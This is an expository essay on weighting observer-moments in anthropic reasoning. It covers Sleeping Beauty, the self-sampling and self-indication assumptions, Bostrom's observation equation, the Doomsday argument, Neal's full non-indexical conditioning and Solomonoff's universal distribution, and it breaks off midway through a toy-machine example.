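# Weighting observer-moments: self-selection assumptions, the universal distribution and updateless decisions

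## What is an observer-moment, and why would anyone weight them?

An observer-moment is a stretch of one observer's experience too short to contain any noticeable change. Epistemologists use the notion to study self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is. Such beliefs become hard to handle when a theory implies that many observers, or many moments in a single life, match one's present experience. Anyone who takes the theory seriously then has to judge which of the matching moments is likely to be the present one. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have proposed rules that give each moment a weight. The simplest rule gives all moments equal weight, while others make a moment's weight depend on a further property, such as the length of the shortest computer program that could single it out.

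### Sleeping Beauty

Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) introduced philosophers to the subject's best-known puzzle. On Sunday, researchers tell a volunteer, Beauty, that they will put her to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her briefly only on Monday. If it lands tails, they will wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they will give her a drug that makes her forget it, and nothing in the room will show which day it is. Beauty understands all of this, goes to sleep, and wakes. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

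Two answers have defenders, 1/2 and 1/3. For the moment it matters less which is right than what sort of question Beauty faces.

Philosophers measure confidence by credence, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and they model a person's uncertainty as a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things could be. On Sunday Beauty considers two worlds, one with heads and one with tails, and gives each a credence of 1/2. When she wakes she is in one of three predicaments, which Elga labels H1 (heads, first waking), T1 (tails, first waking) and T2 (tails, second waking). T1 and T2 lie in the same world, so Beauty could know the whole history of that world and still not know which of the two wakings she is living through.

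Describing Beauty's uncertainty requires centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with a marked individual and a marked time, so it specifies both what the world is like and where in it one is. Beauty has two possible worlds and three centred worlds. (Each waking can be treated as a single observer-moment, since its length doesn't matter here.) In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) argued that someone can know every fact about the world and still not know where in it they are. He imagined two gods who have such complete knowledge. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something, even though he already knew every fact about the world.

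### Where ordinary conditioning runs out

The usual rule for changing one's mind is conditioning. Someone who learns E should move her credence in A to the share of E's old credence that A already had:

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

In effect she crosses out every possibility in which E is false and scales up the rest until they sum to one.

Suppose Beauty applies this rule to possible worlds. Waking rules out neither world, because she knew she would wake however the coin landed, so her credence in heads doesn't change. The two camps dispute whether it should change, and the rule can't settle this because possible worlds don't distinguish T1 from T2. Suppose instead that she applies the rule to centred worlds. On Sunday she is certain that it is Sunday, so H1, T1 and T2 all have zero credence as descriptions of her present situation, and crossing out other possibilities and scaling up the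 rest can't raise a credence of zero.

The same thing happens to people who take no drugs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), a professor is certain at half past eleven that it is not yet noon. Half an hour later he has to give up that certainty, but conditioning can never remove a certainty. Conditioning suits questions whose answers don't change, such as the atomic number of lead. Lewis had expected the move to centred worlds to change decision theory "very little". Most people who work on the problem now accept that the updating rule needs amending, but they disagree about how.

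Dorr and Arntzenius (2016) offer an attractive repair in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*. At every moment, a person takes a fixed set of priors, credences that reflect no evidence at all, and conditions them on everything she knows at that moment, rather than updating yesterday's credences on today's news. This handles forgetting and the passage of time. It also shows that the difficulty lay in choosing the priors, which now have to cover centred worlds, because conditioning only redistributes the credence they assign. We still have to decide how to divide the tails world's prior between T1 and T2, and whether a world should get more in total for having more wakings in it. Elga settles the first question with a principle of indifference, which says that two predicaments that feel the same from inside and lie in the same world deserve equal credence. Hardly anyone objects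 to that in Beauty's case, but it is an extra principle, and his argument needs a further one to connect H1 with T1.

### The argument from a large universe

These questions arise in cosmology as well as in sleep experiments, which makes them harder to avoid. Dorr and Arntzenius illustrate the problem with a hotel. You and 20 friends have booked all 21 rooms. You remember reading about the rooms, but not whether all but one are red or only one is, and you think the two equally likely. Everyone picks a room at random, and yours is red. If you treat your evidence as "someone is in a red room", you have learned nothing, since that was certain either way. The right evidence to use is plainly "I am in a red room". Its probability was 20/21 if all but one of the rooms are red and 1/21 if only one is, so your credence that most are red should rise from 1/2 to 20/21.

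Bostrom's *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (2002) applies the distinction to the universe. Some physical processes are random enough to produce almost anything, given time. An evaporating black hole has a tiny but positive probability of emitting a human brain in any particular state, including the state of having just read a certain number off an instrument. On standard cosmology, if space is open or flat and has the simplest topology, the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many black holes. Every observation a human could make then occurs somewhere with probability one. Bostrom calls a universe large and random enough for this a Big World.

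Now take two Big World theories. On one, the cosmic microwave background (the faint radiation left over from the early universe) has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, the value astronomers measure. On the other it is 3.1 kelvin. Let E be the statement "someone observes 2.7", let T be either theory, and let B be the assumption that we live in a Big World. By Bayes's theorem,

P(T | E, B) = P(E | T, B) × P(T | B) / P(E | B).

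Both P(E | T, B) and P(E | B) are close to one, because even under the 3.1 theory, some deluded brain or freak patch of warm or cold space yields a reading of 2.7. The two terms cancel, and T is as credible after the measurement as before. The derivation doesn't depend on what T is about, so in a big universe no observation could bear on any scientific question. Bostrom treats this as a reductio. Astronomers do learn from their telescopes, so something in the description of their evidence must be wrong.

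Bostrom thinks that insisting our observations are truthful does not avoid the problem. Whatever can produce a brain can also produce a brain with a working thermometer in a room at the right temperature, so truthful observations of every kind occur as well. He agrees that ordinary observers vastly outnumber freak ones, and that we are therefore very unlikely to be freaks. But the step from "few observers are like that" to "I am probably not like that" is already a rule for self-locating belief, and it has no force if the evidence is only that someone sees 2.7.

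Some theorists have tried to do without any such rule by using a richer description of the evidence, such as that someone is in a red room with exactly this pattern of light, these sounds and these memories. This works tolerably well in a small world, because twenty people in red rooms are about twenty times as likely as one to include somebody who fits so detailed a description. Dorr and Arntzenius show how it fails in a large world. In their example, one theory gives a physical constant the value 34.31 and another gives it the value 34.59. Of the people who run a certain experiment, about 1 in 20 get the result 34.31 if the first theory is true, and about 1 in 1,000 if the second is. Getting 34.31 oneself should therefore favour the first theory by about 50 to 1. But if the universe contains enough people, somebody fits even the richest description on both theories, so the result no longer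 favours the first. The approach also favours populous theories merely because they give any description more chances to be satisfied. One defender proposes ignoring the possibility that the universe is so large. Dorr and Arntzenius call this patently unreasonable, and it is hard to take seriously as a response to current cosmology.

So some rule has to connect "I see this" with theories about the whole universe, but the rule need not be simple, and seeing something unusual need not always count against a theory. Suppose someone proposes that ten trillion intelligent lizards live in the Tau Ceti system. If most observers are lizards, a typical observer is a lizard, yet it would be silly to reject the proposal because you are not one. Schwarz's *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures* (2021) offers an explanation. "Tau Ceti" picks out a star by its relation to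 us, as one some way off in our sky, so the hypothesis already places the lizards somewhere other than here. A rule about typical observers applies only when the hypothesis does not itself contain information about who or where we are.

### Measures and their uses

A measure over observer-moments assigns each one a non-negative weight. If the weights have a finite sum, dividing each by that sum gives probabilities. In Beauty's case, weights of 1, 1 and 1 for H1, T1 and T2 give a credence of 1/3 in heads, and weights of 2, 1 and 1 give 1/2. Both give the two tails wakings equal weight, and we can't choose between the two weightings by learning more about the coin or the drug.

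For Bostrom, these probabilities describe how evidence bears on belief, and he stresses that using them doesn't require believing in a cosmic wheel of fortune that assigns souls to bodies. A measure can also give observer-moments unequal weights. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), he allows each moment its own weight, so that a clearer or more intense moment could count for more. *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, a post by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, proposes weights that fall off exponentially with the complexity of the computation behind the experience.

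People want such weights for different purposes, and mixing these up causes a good deal of confusion. One purpose is to estimate where one is, as in Bostrom's example of Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2. He retains no memories, but he can read how the arrangement works on posters in both rooms. If equal stretches of time get equal weight, his credence that he is in Room 1 should be 2/3.

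Predicting what he will experience next requires an account of which moments follow which, as well as their weights. His three hours can be divided into five-minute moments, 24 in Room 1 and 12 in Room 2. If he learns that he is now in Room 1, the probability that his next moment is also there is 23/24, since only the last of the 24 comes just before the move. He couldn't work out that figure from the weights alone, because they would be the same if he had moved back and forth at random and spent the same total time in each room.

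A measure can also guide choices. Suppose Mr. Amnesiac can have one room heated for as long as he is in it. Twice as many of his moments fall in Room 1, so he should heat that one if they all matter equally. But someone could accept all his probabilities and still think the final hour matters more. Christiano wants his measure for something like this purpose. He would judge a distribution over observer-moments by his own preferences and act to make it as desirable as possible. One commenter asked him what these "probabilities" were probabilities of. The question is fair, because a weight used this way may express how much a moment matters rather than how likely one is to be in it.

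Even estimating one's location, which looks like the least controversial of these uses, has its sceptics. *Against Self-Location* (2024) distinguishes pure self-locating uncertainty, such as Beauty's between T1 and T2, from a superficial kind that sounds like uncertainty about location but is really about what the world is like. On this view, rational constraints certainly govern how one updates the superficial kind, but it is doubtful that they govern the pure kind, where no fact about the world is left to find out.

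### How well defined is the unit?

Weighting observer-moments assumes that one can tell what a single observer-moment is. Bostrom's chapter loosely defines one as a brief time-segment of an observer, with no fixed length. He argues that this looseness is harmless, since Mr. Amnesiac arrives at 2/3 whether his moments last five seconds or an hour, provided they are all equally long.

That is right for one observer whose mind runs at a steady rate, but it is less clear for two similar minds running on computers with different clock speeds. Equal slices of clock time give both minds the same number of moments, while equal slices of subjective time, by which Bostrom means the amount of thought and experience that takes place, give the faster mind more. He tentatively finds subjective time more plausible, but he supplies no unit for measuring amounts of experience. He also wonders whether single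 thoughts would make a better unit than stretches of time.

A commenter on Christiano's post raised further problems and suspected that they have no solution. One is where a moment ends in space. If an old memory that takes some effort to recall belongs to the present moment, it is unclear why the notebook on the desk, which holds the same information and is quicker to consult, does not, or why the reference book on the shelf does not. The answer makes little difference to a rule that only counts moments, since Mr. Amnesiac has twice as many in Room 1 whatever each of them contains. But a rule that weights a moment by how hard its contents are to specify can't be applied until someone decides what those contents are.

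Counting observer-moments is difficult when it is unclear how many observers there are. For example, a patient whose main bridge between the halves of the brain has been cut might be one observer or two. Suppose an ordinary person spends two hours in a dark Room 1 while a split-brain patient spends one hour in a dark Room 2, and neither can tell who he is. If the patient is one observer, each should have a credence of 2/3 in being in Room 1. If the patient is two observers, each room contains two observer-hours and the credence drops to 1/2. It is also unclear how much of the bridge a surgeon would have to cut before the patient counted as two observers.

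The same commenter put the thermostat at the bottom of the scale. The philosopher Daniel Dennett is willing to describe a thermostat as believing that the room is at one temperature and wanting it to be at another. The commenter did not think a thermostat is an observer, but saw no principled line between thermostats and people. An equal-weight rule requires such a line, because every system it admits counts in full. A graded measure could avoid a sharp boundary by giving the thermostat a very small weight, though someone would still have to choose that weight.

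## What follows if all observers, or all their moments, count equally?

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) can both give equal weight to all the observers within a world, but they disagree about whether containing more observers makes a world more credible. Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random observer from your reference class in the actual world. The reference class is the set of observers you treat yourself as drawn from, perhaps all humans or all intelligent beings. Under SIA, you favour each possible world in proportion to the number of observers in it who might be you.

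Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, writes both rules as corrections to a prior. Here the prior P(w) is the credence that a world w deserves on ordinary grounds, such as the fairness of a coin. Let n(w) be the number of observers in w whose evidence matches yours, and let r(w) be the number in your reference class. Then

SSA: credence in w is proportional to P(w) × n(w) / r(w)

SIA: credence in w is proportional to P(w) × n(w)

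You scale the results so that they sum to one, then split each world's share equally among the matching observers in it.

SSA and SIA sometimes agree. In one of Carlsmith's cases, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in white rooms either way. On heads, one of them wears a red jacket and nine wear blue. On tails, all ten wear red. You see that your jacket is red. SSA compares the fraction of people in red, 1/10 on heads with 10/10 on tails, while SIA compares the number, 1 with 10. Both give heads a credence of 1/11. Anyone who stayed at the prior of 1/2 would be ignoring the fact that a red jacket is ten times as likely on tails.

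SSA and SIA give different answers when the number of observers depends on the coin. Suppose God creates one person on heads and a million on tails, all in identical rooms. SSA weights each outcome by the fraction of its observers who are in your situation, which is 1/1 on heads and 1,000,000/1,000,000 on tails, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. SIA weights each outcome by the number of such observers, 1 on heads and 1,000,000 on tails, so the probability of heads drops to about one in a million.

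Carlsmith pictures SIA as God pulling people out of a hat full of possible people, so that he is more likely to pull you out if he reaches in more often. In his picture of SSA, God was always going to include you in any world that had room for someone with your evidence, and left to chance only which member of the reference class you would be. Carlsmith finds neither picture satisfying and judges the rules by their results.

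### Beauty's answer depends on the reference class

Sleeping Beauty is one person however the coin lands. If SSA counts whole observers, the fraction of observers who have her evidence is 1 on both heads and tails, so she should give heads probability 1/2. SIA, applied to wakings, gives heads 1/3, because two wakings match her evidence on tails and one does on heads.

The strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA) is SSA applied to observer-moments. Its answer depends on what Beauty puts in her reference class besides the wakings she is unsure about. Suppose she includes k other moments that occur however the coin lands. On heads, 1 of the k + 1 moments in the class matches her evidence. On tails, 2 of the k + 2 do. So

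P(heads) = [1/(k + 1)] / [1/(k + 1) + 2/(k + 2)] = (k + 2) / (3k + 4).

This is 1/2 when k = 0 and 2/5 when k = 2. If she includes every waking of every human being, k is very large and the answer is very close to 1/3. In a wide class, a second waking doubles the number of moments that match hers but hardly changes the size of the class, so SSSA gives nearly the same answer as SIA.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, argues against the narrow class by giving Beauty a companion. A Prince sleeps in the same room, and the experimenters wake him on both days however the coin lands, with the same amnesia in between. When he wakes and finds Beauty awake too, he should give heads 1/3, since she is awake for half of his wakings on heads and for all of them on tails. Beauty has the same information and can follow his reasoning, so it would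 be strange for her to answer 1/2 while accepting that he should answer 1/3. If they share a class that contains both their wakings, they agree on 2/5, because the Prince adds two moments to the class whether the coin lands heads or tails. That figure would change again if a second prince were added.

Neal also has a version without amnesia. A sailor tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. On tails he has a child with each of two women, who live in different ports. On heads he has a child only with the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he hasn't yet read. You are his child, and you haven't read it either. Your mother was certain to have a child by him on tails and had an even chance on heads, so your credence that you are an only child should be 1/3. If you then find that your port comes first, it should rise to 1/2.

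Learning that your port comes first is like Beauty learning that it is Monday, which raises a problem for the answer of 1/2. If she gives H1, T1 and T2 credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, ruling out T2 raises her credence in heads to 2/3. The experimenters could toss the coin on Monday night, in which case she would give heads a credence of 2/3 for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Neal reports Bostrom's reply that her reference class changes when she hears what day it is, so she can answer 1/2 both before and after. One can also object that the sailor's children are two people and Beauty is one. Neal thinks this makes no difference, and I can't see how it would affect the calculation unless one has already decided to count people rather than wakings.

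### Bostrom's observation equation

Bostrom's *Observation Selection Theory* contains a formula that works with any choice of reference class. He calls it the observation equation:

P_α(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ P(w_σ) / |O_α ∩ O(w_σ)|, summed over every σ in O_h ∩ O_e.

- α is the observer-moment doing the reasoning, e is its evidence and h is the hypothesis in question.
- O_e is the set of possible observer-moments of which e is true, and O_h is the set of those of which h is true.
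- σ stands for each moment that belongs to both sets, w_σ is the world that contains it, and P(w_σ) is that world's prior.
- O_α is α's reference class and O(w_σ) is the set of all moments in σ's world, so |O_α ∩ O(w_σ)| is the number of reference-class moments in that world.
- γ is the same sum taken over all of O_e, which makes the credences in h and in its denial add up to one.

Each observer-moment with the evidence gets a weight equal to its world's prior probability divided by the number of reference-class moments in that world. The credence in h is the share of the total weight that goes to moments where h is true.

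For Beauty with the narrow class, H1 gets (1/2)/1 = 1/2, while T1 and T2 get (1/2)/2 = 1/4 each. The total is 1, so heads gets 1/2. With the Prince's wakings included, the class has three moments on heads and four on tails. H1 then gets (1/2)/3 = 1/6, and T1 and T2 get (1/2)/4 = 1/8 each. The total is 5/12, so heads gets (1/6)/(5/12) = 2/5.

The equation also allows one person to use different reference classes at different times. In Bostrom's Incubator case, a machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On tails it creates one observer, who has a black beard. On heads it creates two observers in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Each observer spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on, and each hour counts as one observer-moment. Suppose the lights are on and you have just seen that your beard is black. If all moments belong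 to one class, the class has four members on heads and two on tails. The moment you could be in then has weight 1/8 on heads and 1/4 on tails, so your credence in heads is 1/3. If the moments in which an observer knows their beard is black form a class of their own, that class has one member on either outcome. Both possible moments then have weight 1/2, so your credence in heads is 1/2.

Bostrom argues that separate classes are permissible but not compulsory. One objection is that only the first answer is consistent. In the dark, you would have given heads 1/3 on the supposition that your beard was black, so you should give it 1/3 once you find that it is. Bostrom replies that you have lost a piece of information as well as gained one. You used to know "this moment is in the dark", which is no longer true, and "this moment has a black beard" is now about a different moment.

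But the classes can't be as small as one likes. The smallest possible class contains only moments you can't tell apart from your own. In any world with at least one such moment, the fraction of the class that matches you is then one, so an observation that occurs in two worlds can't favour one of them over the other. This brings back the problem of the two microwave background theories. Bostrom shows the same fault with a smaller example. One theory puts black-bearded people in two of three rooms and a white-bearded person in the third, and another reverses the numbers. Finding that your own beard is black should raise the probability of the first theory from 1/2 to 2/3, which it does if all three people belong to the class, but with the smallest class the probability stays at 1/2.

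Bostrom suspects that choosing a reference class between the smallest and the largest is partly subjective, much like choosing a prior. Neal replies that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas a decision about who belongs in one's reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement, which shouldn't affect one's beliefs about facts. In an example of Carlsmith's, God tosses a coin and creates one human and nine chimps if it lands heads, or ten humans if it lands tails. You wake up human. SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2 if your reference class includes only humans, and 1/11 if it also includes chimps, so you would have to decide whether chimps belong in your class before you could estimate how the coin landed. I think Neal has the stronger argument.

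### Doomsday and Lazy Adam

With all humans in the reference class, SSA leads to the Doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter devised and the philosopher John Leslie developed. Ćirković introduces it with two urns in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*. One urn contains ten numbered balls and the other a million, and you don't know which is which. You draw ball number 7 from the left urn. Your credence that this is the urn with ten balls should rise from 1/2 to about 0.99999. The Doomsday argument treats your place in the order of human births like the number on the ball.

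Neal works through an example. Suppose there will be either 10¹¹ humans in all, because we destroy ourselves fairly soon, or 10¹⁴, because we colonise the galaxy. You think the two equally likely, and you are roughly the 60 billionth human. Under SSA the probability of having exactly that rank is one divided by the total number of humans, so

P(10¹⁴ | your rank) = (1/2 × 10⁻¹⁴) / (1/2 × 10⁻¹¹ + 1/2 × 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 0.001.

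The probability of galactic colonisation has fallen from 1/2 to 1/1000 without any new evidence about asteroids or weapons. SIA undoes this shift because exactly one person has your rank in either world, so n(w) is the same for both and each keeps its prior of 1/2.

Leslie accepts the conclusion. Neal finds it absurd, partly because of what else could change it. If archaeologists discovered that an extra 10¹¹ people had lived in ancient China, your rank would rise, the estimate for the short future would rise to about 2 × 10¹¹, and the odds on colonisation would improve from 1/1,000 to 1/500. This example seems less damaging to me than Neal thinks, since a higher number on the ball should favour the fuller urn. The effect of changing the reference class is harder to defend. If our descendants put computers in their brains before they leave for the stars, and the class excludes such people,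 the argument no longer makes colonisation less likely.

Bostrom's *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* presents a stranger consequence. Adam and Eve are the only humans. They know that they can certainly have a child if they choose to, and that if they do, they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve form the firm intention to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The ordinary probability of that is, say, 1 in 10,000. If the deer comes, there need be no more than two humans. If it doesn't, suppose there will be two billion, in which case Adam had one chance in a billion of being among the first two. Multiplying odds of about 1 to 10,000 by a billion gives odds of about 100,000 to 1 that the deer will come.

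Bostrom denies that Adam has magical powers. SSA implies that Adam should expect the deer, but his expectation can be reasonable and still wrong. An outsider who knew the same facts about the world, but wasn't a member of the reference class, would still put the chance at 1 in 10,000. If a real Adam had tried this, almost certainly no deer would have come. We can say so because we know that billions of people came after him, which he doesn't know. His intention is also only a sign that the deer will come, not a cause, just as a falling barometer doesn't cause rain.

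Ćirković goes further and argues that even backward causation would be harmless. It produces a contradiction only if someone can use the earlier effect to prevent its later cause, which nobody in these cases can do. This clears SSA of inconsistency, but the original complaint was that Adam's confidence is unreasonable, and neither reply makes it look reasonable. Bostrom finds what is left of the paradox "sufficiently repugnant" to give up the universal class. He prefers to put Adam's moments and those of his possible descendants in different classes, as in the Incubator. Carlsmith argues that this solution fails and offers his own version of the case, in which you can expect a rolling boulder to leap out of a puppy's way as long as you firmly intend to create lots of observers if it doesn't.

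### The Presumptuous Philosopher

SIA avoids these results, but critics think its own implications are unacceptable. Suppose that ordinary evidence makes two cosmological theories equally plausible. On theory A there are about ten trillion intelligent species in the universe, and on theory B there are about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes, without further evidence, that A is a trillion times as likely as B. If physicists then run an experiment whose result is a million times as probable on B as on A, she still favours A by a million to one. In practice she would hardly ever change her mind, because fraud, incompetence and bad luck are each a more likely explanation of a contrary result than a one-in-a-trillion theory. Bostrom takes this thought experiment, the Presumptuous Philosopher, as a reason to reject SIA.

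Carlsmith thinks we should consider accepting the result, though he admits he doesn't like it. He opens his case for SIA with the million-person coin toss because it is one of the worst examples for his side. But he thinks SIA's attractive answers are closely tied to its unattractive ones. If a fair coin produces one matching observer on heads and m on tails, SIA gives heads a credence of 1/(m + 1). With m = 2, this is the answer of 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty. With m = 1,000,000,000,000, it is the presumptuous philosopher's near-certainty that the theory with more observers is true. Anyone who accepts the first answer and rejects the second has to explain what goes wrong as m grows.

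Carlsmith also argues that SSA is just as presumptuous about science. Neal's example of intelligent bacteria supports this. Bacteria outnumber humans on Earth by about 10²¹ to one, so someone who uses SSA with all intelligent observers in the class should divide the odds that bacteria are intelligent by 10²¹, because if they were, she would almost certainly have been one. The hypothesis is implausible anyway, but their number isn't a good reason to reject it. SIA doesn't change the odds, since intelligent bacteria wouldn't add anyone who shares her evidence. Still, this comparison only shows that SIA is better than SSA, and Carlsmith leaves open that some third theory is better than both.

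Neal defends the philosopher in some cases but not all. He starts with theories that agree on the size of the universe but differ on how densely observers populate it. The astronomer L. S. Marochnik proposed that Earth-like planets form only at a certain distance from the centre of a galaxy. Suppose this region makes up a tenth of the galaxy and the rival theory allows such planets everywhere. Before anyone measures where the sun is, SIA gives odds of 10 to 1 against Marochnik's theory, because it implies fewer observers. If the sun then turns out to lie in the special region, which was ten times as likely on his theory, the odds return to even. Under SSA, the odds start even and the same finding moves them to 10 to 1 in his favour.

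To decide between these, Neal imagines a few intelligent beings living in the atmosphere of every star, equally numerous on both theories. The ones in our sun know that it lies in the special region and has an inhabited planet. Both theories allow for this equally well, so these beings keep the theories at even odds, just as someone who finds a certain fish in an acidic lake learns nothing about whether it also lives in other lakes. Humans who use SIA agree with the star-beings. Humans who use SSA can agree only if both groups share one reference class, and then the star-beings have to start out favouring Marochnik's theory merely because it makes star-beings a larger share of all observers. This is the same reasoning as in the Doomsday argument, so someone who rejects that argument has little reason to object to SIA here.

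Companions of this kind don't help when the theories differ in the size of the universe, and Neal admits that most people find a trillion-fold preference for the larger universe unreasonable. The physicist Ken Olum has proposed lowering a theory's prior in proportion to the size of the universe it predicts, which exactly cancels the effect. Neal calls this contrived, but he doubts that anyone has a sound basis for priors about the size of the universe. He adds that supporters of the smaller universe could make up the difference by postulating a trillion more universes like it. I think this makes SIA look worse, because it shows how easily a theorist can raise a theory's credence by adding universes to it.

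Ćirković also raises a physical objection to SIA. Observations since 1998 indicate that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which puts some regions permanently beyond our reach. If only observers we could in principle encounter count, then under SIA we should have expected no such horizon. Supporters of SIA can reply that observers beyond the horizon count too.

### Conditioning on everything you remember

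Neal's own proposal, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), uses neither assumption and needs no reference class. You condition on everything you know, including every trivial memory, but only in the form "someone with exactly these memories exists". You leave out the information that this someone is you.

The trivial memories matter a great deal. Suppose you are one of between 1 and 20 subjects in an experiment, with each number equally likely. Each subject tosses a coin three times in a separate room, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject recorded this sequence, the probability that there are n subjects rises from 0.0093 for n = 1 to 0.0690 for n = 20. This looks wrong, because the sequence you got shouldn't be evidence about n. If you also condition on your age, your school, your taste in music and your opinion of rice pudding, the result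 changes. The probability that a given subject has all of these is a tiny number ε, and the probability that one of n subjects has them and tosses your sequence is very nearly n × ε/8. The factor ε/8 cancels, and the probability of n subjects becomes n/210, the same result as reasoning that a larger experiment was more likely to recruit you.

Beauty's case works in the same way. Her two wakings on tails won't be exactly alike, since a fly might crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. If any one waking has a probability ε of matching her present experience in every detail, the probability that some waking does is ε on heads and 2ε − ε² on tails. So

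P(heads) = ε / (ε + 2ε − ε²) = 1 / (3 − ε).

For any realistic ε this is 1/3 to many decimal places. FNC also blocks the Doomsday argument, because the existence of a 60 billionth human with your memories doesn't depend on how many people come later.

It does inherit some of the philosopher's presumption, since more inhabited planets mean more chances for someone like you to exist. Neal finds a limit to this in the fact that we have never met any aliens. Let p be the probability that someone with your memories arises if no other species interferes, and let fpV be the expected number of species that would have interfered, where f reflects how readily they spread or make contact and V how many places and times they could have come from. Then the probability that you exist is

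p × exp(−fpV),

which is highest when fpV = 1. Beyond that point, a more fertile galaxy makes you less likely, because somebody would probably have colonised the Earth first.

The more serious problem is that FNC fails in a large enough universe. If each of n observers independently has probability ε of having your memories, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. While this is small, it grows in proportion to n, and FNC agrees with SIA. Once n is much larger than 1/ε, the probability is practically one on every theory, and conditioning on it changes nothing. Neal estimates how large a universe this takes. If each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons stores a single bit, there are about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of memories. On generous assumptions, the observable universe has held about 10⁴² observers. FNC therefore works unless the universe is vastly larger than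 the part we can see.

Inflationary cosmology, however, favours an infinite universe, as Neal acknowledges. In such a universe someone has your exact memories whatever the temperature of the microwave background, so astronomers again learn nothing from their instruments. Neal advocates ignoring infinity for now, as everyone does in daily life, and doubts that the difference between a vast universe and an infinite one can matter to inferences about our neighbourhood. That may be good practical advice, but it sets aside a leading theory because the method doesn't work in an infinite universe. Carlsmith points out that the method can also fail in a small world. If the people in red jackets are exact copies of one another, a single one makes it certain that someone has your evidence, so FNC leaves the probability of heads at 1/2, while SSA and SIA both give 1/11.

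### Infinitely many observers

Infinity is a problem for SSA and SIA as well, because equal weights can't be turned into probabilities over a countably infinite set. Suppose a world contains infinitely many observer-moments, m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on, each with the same probability p. The probabilities must sum to one. If p is zero, they sum to zero. If p is greater than zero, any finite number of moments larger than 1/p already has a total probability greater than one.

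The proof assumes that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities add up in the usual way. Without this assumption, every moment can have probability zero while the whole collection has probability one. But then the equal weights no longer fix the probability of any infinite group. Suppose infinitely many observers have black beards and infinitely many have white ones. If you list them alternately, the fraction with black beards approaches 1/2. If you list two black beards for every white one, it approaches 2/3, even though both lists contain the same people. A natural order, such as distance from some point in space, would determine the fraction, but that order doesn't follow from the idea that everyone counts equally.

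In the observation equation, every moment in a world with infinitely many moments gets the world's prior divided by infinity, which is zero. If all the worlds in question are like this, γ is zero too, and the credence comes out as zero divided by zero. SIA gives a world with infinitely many matching observers all the credence over any finite world, as long as the infinite world's prior isn't zero. But it can't compare two infinite worlds. Twice a countable infinity is the same countable infinity, so the two-to-one ratio that gave Beauty her answer of 1/3 disappears. Carlsmith counts this against both rules, perhaps a little more heavily against SIA. Unequal weights can sum to one, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do. The universal distribution restores a probability this way, by counting some moments more than others.

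## How does the universal distribution weight an observer-moment?

An infinite list of observer-moments can have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but there must be a rule for which moment gets which weight. The universal distribution gives more weight to things that shorter computer programs can produce. The computer engineer Wei Dai applied it to observer-moments in the late 1990s. In an April 1999 email, he rejected equal weights because they can't be spread over infinitely many observers.

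### Feeding a computer random bits

The universal distribution comes from Ray Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964). Solomonoff wanted a general method for predicting how a sequence of observations will continue, which required a starting probability for every possible sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that his method reconciles two old rules for judging theories. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, while William of Occam advised discarding all but the simplest. Solomonoff's method keeps every theory that fits and gives the simpler ones more weight.

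The construction needs a universal computer, a machine that, given the right program, can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Programs and outputs are both strings of 0s and 1s. The machine reads its program one bit at a time and has to stop reading when the program is complete, so no program can be the beginning of a longer one. If 01 is a program, 0110 isn't. Computer scientists call such programs self-delimiting.

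Now toss a fair coin each time the machine asks for a bit. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program is 1/2 multiplied by itself once for each bit of the program. Several programs may print the same string x, so the chance that the machine prints x and halts is

m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p that outputs x.

This is the universal distribution.

The total weight is finite because the programs are self-delimiting. If all 2ⁿ strings of n bits were programs, those of each length would have a total weight of 2ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. With self-delimiting programs, no run of coin tosses can begin with two different programs, so their weights, which are the chances of tossing them, add up to at most one. The sum is less than one because some runs start a computation that never ends. Dividing each weight by the total turns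 the weights into probabilities.

Standish (1999), in *White Rabbits, Measure and Max*, pictures this another way, with strings that are all infinitely long and equally weighted. Only the first n bits of a string carry information, and the rest can be anything. A world that takes fewer bits to specify leaves more bits free, so a larger share of the strings describe it, and each extra bit needed halves that share.

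No program can calculate m(x) exactly. You could run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and add the weight of each one that halts and outputs x. The total would rise towards m(x), but you wouldn't know how close it was, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever halt. The cryptographer Hal Finney, who wrote a short *Summary of UDASSA*, considered an approximation good enough for his purposes.

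### A machine with 22 programs

A toy machine shows how the sum works. It isn't universal, since it can print only strings of four bits, and it accepts only these programs:

- 0 followed by one bit, which prints that bit four times
- 10 followed by two bits, which prints the pair twice
- 11 followed by four bits, which prints those four bits unchanged

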